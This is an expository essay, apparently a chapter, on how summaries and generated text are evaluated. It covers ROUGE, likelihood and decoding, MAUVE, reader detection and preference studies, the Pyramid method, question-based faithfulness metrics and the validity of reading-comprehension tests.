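The case for ROUGE is mostly practical. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same score every time, so two laboratories can compare results years apart if they use the same references and settings. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and they can also be bad, as the crowd workers' ratings in SummEval were.

ROUGE can also tell weak systems from stronger ones fairly well, because a summary that is gibberish or misses the article's subject will share few words with any sensible reference. Even in the OpenAI study, models trained on preferences for Reddit posts did better on news articles than models trained by imitation on the same posts, according to both ROUGE and human ratings. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Peyrard that the standard metrics agree with one another in the range where older systems scored but diverge in the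 range of newer ones. *FFCI* (2020) makes the related point that metrics developed on old datasets do not necessarily perform well on modern systems. ROUGE suited the summaries of 2004 but has become less useful as summaries have improved.

Some tasks also call for measuring overlap itself. Bommasani and Cardie use ROUGE-L to compare the sentences within a single summary, where a high score means the summary is repetitive.

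It is harder to establish how much researchers still rely on ROUGE in 2025 and 2026. Galileo's *ROUGE Metric*, an undated page from an AI evaluation company, calls it the most widely reported summarisation metric "more than two decades later". A vendor's blog is weak evidence, though it would be surprising if researchers had stopped using a metric so familiar and easy to compute. The page advises against using ROUGE alone in working products, and recommends adding a metric such as BERTScore and a language model as judge.

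## Why probable text is not the same as good text

Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing one word at a time, so they can assign a probability to any text. This probability needs no reference summary and seems like a natural measure of quality. For example, a competent model gives "the council delayed the closure" a far higher probability than the same words in reverse.

### What next-word training rewards

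At each step, the model reads the words so far and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The log-likelihood of a text of n words is the sum

log P(text) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | words 1 to n − 1)

where the bar means "given". Training raises this sum over a large collection of human texts. Each term is zero if the model was certain of the word the person wrote, and more negative the less probable the model thought it. Flipping the sign gives the loss, which training lowers.

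Suppose two models are certain of every word in the library reference except "delayed" and "petition". Each model divides its probability between the right word and one alternative:

| | "delayed" | "postponed" | "petition" | "fire" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The loss in both rows is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.9, or about 0.80. Model 1 writes "postponed" half the time, which does no harm, while Model 2 adds a false claim about a fire half the time. Their losses are equal because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the words the person wrote.

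Unlimited data and a perfect model would remove the problem. People summarising this passage sometimes write "postponed" and almost never "fire", and a model would reach the lowest possible loss by matching those frequencies. But real models fall short of that minimum, and training them to reduce the loss doesn't prioritise removing the invented fire over changing the verb.

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why likelihood and quality diverge, including this failure to weight errors by importance. They also point out that training raises the probability of every human text in the dataset, including the bad ones. Many CNN/DailyMail references don't say what the story is about, and a model that learned to include this information anyway would have a higher loss on them.

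During training, a language model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but when it writes a summary, it has to continue from its own words. One odd choice can produce a context unlike anything in the training data, where the model's predictions are less reliable and another odd choice is more likely.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether log-probability could predict which of two finished summaries people would prefer. On pairs written by their models trained on human preferences, it matched the labellers' choices no more than 50% of the time, compared with 62% for the reward model. Using a larger model to compute the probabilities did not reliably help. ROUGE also failed on these difficult pairs, so probability may still be useful for rejecting gibberish like Candidate C. Length may also have contributed to the low agreement, since every added word lowers a text's total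 log-probability and these labellers tended to prefer longer summaries.

### The most probable continuation

If probability measured quality, the most probable continuation of a passage would be the best one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tried to find such continuations with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. They gave it the openings of web pages and had it write up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

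Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once to find a continuation with a high total probability. Pure sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. The table also includes nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
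| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Perplexity expresses the average loss per token as a number of choices. At a perplexity of 12, the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. A passage counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

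Greedy decoding and beam search found text that was much more probable than human writing according to GPT-2, but much of it was repetitive. For a prompt about whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia, the most probable text repeated, sentence after sentence, that the number of stranded whales had increased by more than 50 per cent. Each time a phrase was repeated, the model gave a higher probability to repeating it again. With another prompt, very wide beam searches produced no continuation, because stopping immediately was the most probable choice.

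Human text rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row. It soon reaches a less predictable word that tells the reader something. In the library passage, "4,000" is worth including because it is hard to guess. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this variation in predictability is a basic property of language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which imply that people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, the most probable text would still not be the best text, even with larger models trained to predict each word.

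Pure sampling has the opposite problem, because it sometimes draws nonsensical tokens. At each step, tens of thousands of tokens have tiny, badly estimated probabilities that add up. If nonsensical tokens had a combined probability of just 1% at each step, a 200-token passage would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. For the whale prompt, pure sampling produced a made-up animal name, "umidauda". Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such cutoffs work, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur in that context.

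Changing how a program picks words leaves the model's probabilities as they were. *Unlikelihood training*, which *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) describes, changes the objective itself. It adds a penalty to the loss at each step:

loss = −log P(right word) − α × the sum of log(1 − P(c)) over a list of unwanted words c

The list can contain words that the text has already used, and α sets the size of the penalty. This discourages repetition, but someone first had to notice that repetition was a fault and add a penalty for it to the formula. Discouraging invented details, such as the fire, would require a separate penalty.

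High probability does less harm when a source text limits what can come next. Stiennon and colleagues used greedy decoding for their summaries because it worked better than the random methods they tried. Less probable text is therefore not always better. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes that good text carries about as much information, measured as negative log-probability, as human language does on average. People's ratings of human and machine text gave this idea some preliminary support.

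### Comparing whole collections of text

It is easy to produce bad text that has the same average probability as human text. For *MAUVE* (2021), Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately generated bad text with GPT-2 by choosing the first 15% of tokens at random and the rest so that the overall perplexity matched that of human text. The result differed from human text in perplexity by only 0.05, compared with 1.54 for text from nucleus sampling.

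MAUVE compares a large collection of machine texts with a large collection of human ones. It looks for two kinds of error: the model may write things that people wouldn't, or fail to write things that people would.

1. Collect thousands of texts of each kind, and use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style.
2. Sort the lists into clusters of similar texts, 500 by default.
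3. Count the share of human texts (P) and machine texts (Q) in each cluster.
4. Measure how far P and Q each diverge from a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q.

MAUVE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the cluster shares of human text (P) and machine text (Q) with a mixture of the two (R). For human text, the divergence is KL(P|R), the sum over all clusters of P × log(P/R), which is zero when P and R are the same. MAUVE uses the mixture because comparing P with Q directly would give infinity if any cluster contained human texts but no machine texts. KL(Q|R) captures machine text that is unlike human text, and KL(P|R) captures human text that the machine fails to produce. Varying the mixture weight λ between 0 and 1 traces a curve, and the area under it, after rescaling, is the MAUVE score. A score of 1 means that the two collections have identical shares in every cluster.

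Greedy decoding scored 0.02 on MAUVE, pure sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. MAUVE's ranking of eight versions of GPT-2's output nearly matched the ranking from crowd workers who judged which text was more human-like, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was lower, at 0.81, when they judged which text was more interesting.

MAUVE can't judge a single text, because one text falls into only one of the 500 clusters and can't show what share of texts belongs in each. A model that wrote only excellent match reports would score poorly against a newspaper's full output, so a low score doesn't mean that the individual texts are bad. Candidate B would probably fall into the same cluster as the true reference, so replacing one with the other would leave the score unchanged. Pillutla and colleagues designed MAUVE for open-ended writing and left summarisation to future work.

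### Whether readers can tell

Another approach is to show people a text and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, put this question to 780 untrained online workers, who each read five stories, news articles or recipes. The workers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was GPT-3, about the 50% expected from guessing. The most effective of three kinds of brief training, three practice texts with explanations, raised accuracy to only 55%.

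This doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote as well as people. In a sample of 150 explanations, readers commented on form, such as spelling and tone, nearly twice as often as on content. Some cited spelling mistakes as evidence of a human author, while others cited them as evidence of a machine. In many explanations, readers doubted that a machine could write about human feelings or intentions. One cited a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son. Clark and colleagues concluded that researchers should test whether a text is useful to someone, which is close to Spärck Jones's advice about summaries.

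More experienced readers can do much better, at least with later models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 human-written articles and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro write 150 more with the same titles. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing flagged 93% of the machine articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of those five was wrong once, even though the models had been told to avoid sounding like AI in some of the articles.

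The experiment had only five readers, and the researchers recruited four of them because they resembled an early participant who had done almost perfectly. One of the five detected only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. Still, the experiment shows that "indistinguishable from human" is an incomplete standard unless we specify the reader.

Judging text by how hard it is to detect as machine-written can favor traits that don't make it better. Experienced readers noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while models varied it with "notes" and "explains". They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, so a model could become harder to detect by making mistakes. Other clues, such as vague, optimistic conclusions and a lack of originality, were more closely related to quality.

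### Which text readers prefer

People can also choose the text they think is better without guessing who wrote it. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares studies of creative writing that reached conflicting results. Ordinary readers often preferred machine text, in one case over work by canonical poets, while literary experts preferred human text. The paper attributes much of the conflict to differences between readers. But the studies also used different writers and models, so the comparison alone can't show how much of the conflict is due to the readers.

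A stronger test gives both groups the same texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American postgraduate writing programmes. The writers and three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Each writer and model received the same 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

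In another condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and values above 1 favour the machine.

| | Prompted models | Models trained on the author's books |
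|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, expert readers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Writing quality, general readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| Closeness to the author's style, expert readers | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Closeness to the author's style, general readers | 1.06 | 16.65 |

With prompting alone, the experts strongly favoured the human passages, while the general readers favoured the machine's for quality. After the extra training, both groups favoured the machine's. The experts' preferences changed much more for style than for quality, so they evidently distinguished good imitation from good prose.

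*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports on the same writing task with 131 general readers, so it is a closer look at that experiment rather than an independent replication. Chakrabarty and Dhillon decided each comparison by majority vote. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, but general readers preferred the machine's in 62%. In explaining their choices, general readers mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

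General readers showed a real preference on average, but individual readers often disagreed. On writing quality, their agreement beyond chance was 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 after the extra training, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among experts. An average over hundreds of general readers can therefore show a clear winner but predict little about what the next reader will like.

The extra training was still next-word training, but on better texts. This complicates the case against likelihood, because a model can learn a good deal of what experts value by predicting the right books. It also fits the objection by Stiennon and colleagues that a model trained on likelihood imitates bad texts as readily as good ones. It doesn't show that likelihood could be used to select the right books, or that it would penalize a serious factual error more than a clumsy synonym.

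Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. Expert readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage the more machine-like Pangram rated it. General readers were much less sensitive to this, and favoured prompted passages that Pangram could easily identify.

The experiment is a limited test of good writing. Writing a short passage with its events supplied in advance doesn't test whether a model can construct a plot, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. In later interviews with 21 of the writers, some who learned that they had preferred machine text began to see the value of writing in its process and intention, which no reader can assess from the text alone.

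### What readers call slop

"Slop" is a popular name for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. People define it in different ways, which suggests that text quality is not a single property. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, language technology, philosophy and related fields to define it. They grouped the answers into seven kinds of fault: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone.

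Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some written by people and some by models, and machine-written answers to search questions. They first said whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages. They marked much the same passages, with pairwise overlap between 0.64 and 0.80, where 1 is complete overlap. But they had essentially no agreement beyond chance on whether a text was slop overall, with scores from −0.12 to 0.11. A second statistic, better suited to cases where people use one label more often than the other, gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

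Some evidence suggests that a general quality underlies the different faults. Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labelled slop, and all seven faults predicted that label when Shaib and colleagues combined news with answers to questions. But the faults that mattered depended on the text's purpose. In news, the significant predictors were incoherence, tone, low density, irrelevance and bias. In answers to questions, factual errors and poor structure were the strongest predictors.

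The language models GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the copy-editors but labelled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the copy-editors. Agreement between the models and the copy-editors was close to zero. Since the copy-editors hardly agreed with one another on this label, the result is weak evidence about how well the models judge writing, but it suggests that the label is a poor target for training.

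"Human-quality" can therefore mean several things. Text can resemble human writing statistically, escape detection by a particular reader or please that reader, and doing one doesn't guarantee doing the others. These properties are related, as the expert readers' dislike of detectable prose suggests, but a claim of human quality means little without a stated reader and purpose. A summary could pass all these tests and still be false. Candidate B reads like something a person would write, and a reader would have to check the passage to discover that the fire is invented.

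## Checking a summary fact by fact

A reader who checks Candidate B against the passage will probably take its claims one at a time: the council delayed the closure, the delay lasts until June, and there was a fire. The last is false. Several methods turn this kind of check into a score. They compare facts instead of wording, so an accurate paraphrase can get full marks, but somebody still has to decide which facts to look for and how much each should count.

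### The Pyramid method

In *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, Passonneau and Nenkova (2003) accepted that no single summary is best. They collected summaries from several people and judged a fact's importance by how many of them mentioned it. Their four-step approach became known as the Pyramid method.

1. Several people summarise the same source.
2. An annotator looks for information that recurs across their summaries, in whatever wording, and labels each piece. The pieces are called content units, and they range from a single date to a whole clause.
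3. Each unit gets a weight, which is the number of summaries that contain it.
4. The annotator finds the units in a new summary, adds up their weights, and divides by the highest total that the same number of units could have reached.

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gives an example from six summaries of an industrial espionage case. One writer mentioned "the hiring of Jose Ignacio Lopez" by Volkswagen, and another wrote "He left GM for VW". The wording differs, but all six summaries contain the fact that Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so this fact has a weight of 6. Only three include the date of his move, March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. Usually a few facts have high weights and a great many have a weight of 1, which gives the pyramid its shape.

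Suppose three people summarise the library passage, with these results:

| Content unit | Weight | In Candidate A | In Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council delayed the closure | 3 | yes | yes |
| The delay lasts until June | 2 | yes | yes |
| Residents petitioned | 2 | yes | no |
| The council has not explained the savings | 1 | no | no |

Candidate A has three units with a total weight of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. No three units could total more, so it scores 7/7. Candidate B also has three units, but its third is the fire, which no writer mentioned, so that unit has a weight of zero and B scores 5/7. The Pyramid method correctly ranks A above B, whereas every version of ROUGE wrongly ranked B higher.

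If Candidate B said "on Tuesday" instead of "after a fire", it would be entirely true but would still score 5/7, because none of the three writers mentioned the day. The false cause therefore gets no extra penalty for being false. It lowers the score only by taking up space that a scoring fact could have used.

Nenkova and colleagues also define a modified score, which divides by the best total possible with the average number of units in the human summaries. In the library example that average is 2.67, or about three, so Candidate B gets 5/7 whether or not it mentions the fire. Although it ignores invented content, the modified score separated systems better than the original in a large 2005 trial and was less sensitive to annotators' errors. Annotators also had less work, because they no longer had to split up content that was missing from the pyramid.

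The method needs more than one or two writers. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored some of the summaries against others. One summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on which single human summary they compared it with. They treated differences below 0.06 as meaningless and took the results from nine writers as correct. By that standard, comparisons between summaries were wrong 35% of the time with one writer and 10% of the time with five. With four or more writers, a clearly worse summary never scored higher than a better one.

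Checking summaries this way takes a lot of work. In the 2005 trial, volunteers checked 250-word summaries against pyramids, which had between 88 and 171 units in the six sets that two people annotated separately. The annotators' agreement on which units a summary contained ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although their scores for the summaries were closer than that suggests. Two other judges rated how well each summary responded to its assigned topic. The modified pyramid score correlated with their ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, and ROUGE-2 at 0.92 and 0.88. Counting word pairs, as ROUGE-2 does, therefore ranked the 2005 systems about as well as careful reading did, but a pyramid also shows which important facts a summary left out.

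The Pyramid method measures only which content a summary includes. Nenkova and colleagues assume that someone will check the quality of the writing separately, and reordering a summary's sentences doesn't directly affect its score.

### How far people agree on what matters

Popularity is a sensible measure of importance only if people agree to some extent. Passonneau and Nenkova recount the oldest evidence, a 1961 experiment that found little agreement. Six people each chose 20 representative sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. All six agreed on an average of only 1.6 sentences per article. When they chose again, they matched their own earlier choices just 55% of the time.

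Comparing people's choices of whole sentences is a strict test of agreement, because two people can pick different sentences that make much the same point. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, found that people's choices varied less than chance would predict, but much more than those of programs that chose sentences by counting frequent words. The programs agreed closely with one another but hardly at all with people, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a method chooses well. Resnick (1961), in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences*, suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences.

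Different people's summaries agree only somewhat more when compared by facts instead of sentences. Kolluru and Gotoh (2005), in *On the Subjectivity of Human Authored Short Summaries*, had four people summarise 51 broadcast news stories in about 15 words each. Each person also wrote two to four questions that their own summary answered. A judge then tried to answer each person's questions from the other people's summaries. The judge found the expected answer to 47% of the questions, or 61% with partly relevant answers included, and found no answer to 35%.

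One of the stories was an interview with an anthropologist about romantic attraction. One person wrote that women look for status and men for physical traits. Another wrote only that culture and chemistry both play a role in romance. A third mentioned dopamine and asked which chemical controls attraction, a question that can't be answered from the other two summaries. All three are reasonable summaries of the interview.

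Some of this disagreement comes from the lack of space, since longer summaries tended to answer more questions. The questions themselves also contribute. One writer liked to ask things such as "What is being discussed?", and other people's summaries at least partly answered 80% of that writer's questions, compared with 55% to 59% for the other three. This suggests that a score can depend heavily on who sets the questions, though the exact figures are uncertain because there was only one judge.

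Writers who are told what to cover still write different summaries. For *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2022), trained writers read science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words and answered five questions about each, one of which asked for the plot. Four writers answered each question. On average, two answers to the same question shared 33.4% of their distinct words and 8.7% of their word pairs, compared with 19.7% and 2.7% for summaries of different stories.

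Counting shared words understates how much content texts share, though. One question asked what a story's Crime Prevention Association was and what it did. All four writers explained that it prevented crime. In the opening lines that the paper prints, two of them mention that it sends offenders to hospital for treatment, and only one mentions the robot bartenders who keep customers from getting drunk. These facts form a small pyramid, with the one all four writers included at the top and those that fewer chose to include below it.

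The writers also ranked one another's answers. A single writer's ranking matched the combined ranking in 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This overstates agreement because the combined ranking includes that writer's own vote, but it suggests that people who write different summaries can still recognise good ones.

Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE's correlation with human ratings of 200 summaries by two models was close to zero, whether they used one human-written reference summary or four. With four, they took the best score against any single reference. This procedure ignores what the references have in common, which the Pyramid method depends on.

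Adding more writers would never complete the list of facts. Nenkova and colleagues cite a study in which researchers collected 50 summaries of one text and found that new content kept appearing as they added more. Five writers may be enough to rank summaries reliably, but the pyramid can still omit a true and useful fact.

Popularity is also an odd measure of importance for a reader with unusual needs. The summary "The council has not said how it will replace the savings" contains one unit, with a weight of 1. The best single unit has a weight of 3, so the summary scores 1/3. If the three writers had all been finance officers, it would probably have scored 3/3. Weighting facts by votes doesn't settle Spärck Jones's question about the reader, because the weights depend on whom the researchers ask to write.

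### Asking questions of the summary and the source

The Pyramid method doesn't check summaries against the source, so it relies on the human writers having got their facts right, which is a poor assumption for some datasets. XSum, for example, is a collection of BBC stories that treats each article's first sentence as its summary. Studies cited in the *SQuALITY* paper found that 30% to 50% of these summaries contained facts that the rest of the article didn't support.

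Question-based metrics use the source itself as the standard. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced one called QAGS. Their idea was that if a summary is faithful, a question about it should get a similar answer from the summary and from the source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) sets out the steps, which a computer can carry out without any human summaries:

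1. One model picks out names and key phrases in the summary and writes questions to which they are the answers.
2. Another model answers those questions from the source.
3. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

For Candidate B, the first model might generate questions about which library the council delayed closing, until when, and after what event. The summary's answers are Hill Street, June and a fire, while the passage's are Hill Street, June and a petition of 4,000 signatures. Two of three answers match, so the score is about 0.67, and the mismatched pair shows where the error is. Wang and colleagues reported that QAGS agreed with human judgements of factual consistency substantially better than earlier automatic metrics did.

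An invented fire still counts in the average as one mistake among several correct answers, and the program can catch it only if it generates a question about the fire. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), which describes a summarisation system for languages with fewer resources, QAGS begins by extracting a set number of named entities from the summary. Hill Street is a named entity but a fire is not, so a program that generated questions only about names and dates could give Candidate B a perfect score.

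QAGS also can't detect omissions, because all its questions come from the summary. "The council made a decision about a library" would pass easily. *QuestEval* (2021) adds a second set of questions, generated from the source, and checks whether the summary can answer them. A source contains far too many facts for a short summary to cover, so a trained component called the Weighter assigns each question a weight for importance. The part of the score that measures coverage is

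coverage = the sum of (weight × probability that the summary answers the question) ÷ the sum of the weights

Suppose the only two questions about the library passage are how long the council has delayed the closure and what the councillors left unexplained. The reference summary answers only the first. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which would suit the resident, the summary's coverage is 0.9. If the weights are reversed, which would suit the finance officer, its coverage is 0.1.

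*QuestEval* reports much better agreement with human judgements than existing metrics, so the weights are evidently useful on average. But the formula can't produce a score without a measure of what is important, and a program can learn that only from examples of what somebody considered important. Anyone who writes questions to test reading has to make a similar choice about what is important.

### Letting a model guess the missing words

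BLANC avoids choosing questions by testing whether a summary helps a language model reconstruct the source. It hides some of the words in the source, one sentence at a time, and the model tries to fill them in with and without help from the summary. The summary's score is how much it improves the model's results. In the BLANC-help version, the model reads the summary before each attempt. In BLANC-tune, it gets a little extra training on the summary first.

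If the hidden word is "signatures" in "residents collected 4,000 signatures", Candidate A should help the model because it contains the word. Candidate B contains "fire", which is no use here. None of the three candidates is likely to help if the hidden word is "savings" in the second sentence.

BLANC treats every hidden word as equally important instead of using a list of important facts. A subject's weight therefore increases with the number of words about it in the source and how hard those words are to guess. A long description of the reading room could count for more than a short sentence about the library's closure. A copy of the entire source would score highest, so a fair comparison has to limit the length of summaries.

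In *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?* (2020), Vasilyev and Bohannon, two of BLANC's developers, tested BLANC-tune on the summaries and expert ratings that Fabbri and colleagues collected. Even with settings chosen to match human scores, the correlation was only 0.14 for coherence and 0.26 for relevance. These correlations are for individual summaries, so they can't be compared with the rankings of whole systems that Fabbri and colleagues reported.

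Vasilyev and Bohannon argue that a low correlation doesn't necessarily count against the metric, because real readers use a summary to work out what a text contains rather than to rate it out of five. They propose choosing the settings that extract the most help from summaries. Much the same settings came out best for CNN summaries, Daily Mail summaries, the first two sentences of news stories and two random sentences. The choice is therefore stable, but it could still be a bad one, since it isn't obvious that settings which suit random sentences equally well help the metric identify good summaries.

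Their other experiment does weaken the case for treating human scores as the truth. When they calculated BLANC using only the part of each article that the summary helped with most, its scores agreed better with the experts' scores. They suspect that annotators, after reading a summary, look closely only at the part of the article it seems to describe. If so, a metric could match human ratings more closely by leaving out the parts of the article that annotators skimmed.

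### How well faithfulness can be checked now

The question-based metrics date from a time when models often made crude errors, such as accusing a teacher of a shooting. Many later errors are harder to trace to a single name or phrase. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models for conclusions stated more broadly than in the original. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

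Suppose a study reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 elderly patients, and the summary says that the drug lowers blood pressure. Both texts give the same answer when asked which drug it was, and nearly the same answer when asked what it does. The summary is wrong because it changes the tense and leaves out the group of patients. It can't answer a question about who took part, but a metric like *QuestEval* would count that as the kind of omission every summary has to make. Here the omission turns a modest finding into advice that a doctor might follow for a 30-year-old patient.

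Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the difficulty for the checker remains. Splitting a summary into small facts makes each one easier to verify but can separate a claim from the conditions that made it true. Checking each sentence on its own has the same weakness.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

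These error rates don't measure summarisation alone, because the assistants also had to find their own sources. An outdated answer may match the old article it came from, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. A claim can also be true but credited to a broadcaster that never made it. Finding these faults required journalists who knew the news.

Fact-by-fact checking does specify a useful part of quality. The passage either supports the claim about a fire or it doesn't, and the answer is the same for the resident and the finance officer. Vasilyev and Bohannon say that nearly all the qualities people want in a summary are subjective, "arguably except the factual consistency". That exception is clearest for single, simple claims, because deciding whether a generalisation goes too far can take judgement.

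A person or a program can also check any summary's coverage once someone has listed the facts a particular reader needs. The finance officer, for example, could put the unexplained savings at the top of her list. None of these methods could produce that list without information about who she is.

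## What reading comprehension tests measure

Schools had to decide which parts of a text matter long before computers could summarise one. Examiners can't observe understanding directly, so they ask questions about a passage and treat the answers as evidence. Someone has to choose the questions and decide which answers to accept.

A reading test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, reading comprehension. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast something else, such as college grades, which is easier to check. A vocabulary test might forecast grades well without showing whether anyone can follow an argument. In *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), Sorrells and Britton repeat Just and Carpenter's complaint that the makers of standard reading tests had concentrated on prediction, with no detailed account of how a reader works out the organisation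 of a text. *Cognitive Psychology and the SAT* adds that validation should explain why some questions are harder than others. If a test measures reading, the difficulty of its questions should come from the reading they require.

Much of the evidence concerns the SAT, which American colleges use in admissions. The College Board owns the test, and researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS) have published many studies of it.

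### A main-idea question asks for the best summary

The writer of a multiple-choice reading question writes a question about a passage, one correct answer (the key) and several wrong ones (the distractors), which should tempt someone who has not understood the passage. Test makers then try the question on students. They check how many get it right, and whether students who do well on the rest of the test also do better on this question. Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, report that the College Board collected about 16 million responses from 940,000 students before it launched the digital SAT.

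Trials like these catch confusing questions, but they compare each question only with the others. If a whole test rewarded spotting test writers' habits, a new question that rewarded the same skill would pass. Sorrells and Britton also cite older research suggesting that the questions that best separate good readers from poor ones often concern peripheral details. Choosing questions by how well they separate readers can therefore fill a test with trivia.

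Here is an invented question about the library passage: "Which choice best states the main idea of the passage?"

- (A) Faced with a petition, the council put off closing a library but did not explain how it would replace the savings.
- (B) The council delayed closing Hill Street library until June after a fire.
- (C) Residents collected 4,000 signatures.
- (D) Public libraries are struggling to survive.

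The correct answer is (A). Option (B) is false, (C) is true but covers a single detail, and (D) makes a claim far broader than anything in the passage. The test taker compares four very short summaries for faithfulness and coverage and picks the best. Anyone who could state exactly what makes the correct answer best, for any passage, would have most of a definition of a good summary. Test writers can do without that definition because they only need one option to be clearly better than the others, which they can arrange by writing three bad ones.

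Suppose the test writers had instead offered the options "After a petition, Hill Street library will stay open until June" and "The council gave up a saving without saying how it would replace it". Both are true, but the resident would choose the first and the finance officer the second. A competent test writer would never offer them together, because good readers would disagree and the question would do badly in trials. Multiple-choice questions get near-unanimous answers partly because their writers leave out comparisons that divide careful readers.

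The answer key still depends on the test writers' judgement. David Owen, a critic of the SAT, points out that ETS asks for the "best" answer, which isn't necessarily a good answer or even a correct one. Sorrells and Britton had 32 experts read passages and answer the multiple-choice questions on them, with two experts for each passage. The experts agreed with the key on 93.8% of questions from a military entrance test but on only 82.9% of questions from the SAT. Some of the disagreements were presumably careless errors by the experts, but probably not all of them were.

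### Answering without the passage

The most direct way to check whether a reading test requires reading is to remove the passage. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues did this in two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance. Students who did better without the passages tended to have higher SAT verbal scores, and officially harder questions tended to be harder without the passages too. The researchers concluded that performance depended substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

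FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) gives figures from a follow-up that Katz and Lautenschlager published in 1994. Students without passages answered 36% of the questions correctly on the old SAT and 43% on its replacement, the SAT-I. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would give 20%. If a student knows a share k of the answers outright and guesses at the rest, then

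share correct = k + 0.2 × (1 − k)

For a result of 43%, k is about 0.29, so the students without passages did as well on the SAT-I as someone who knew 29% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest. On the old test, k is 0.20. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, so it has an interest in results that make the tests look bad, but these figures fit the pattern in the other studies.

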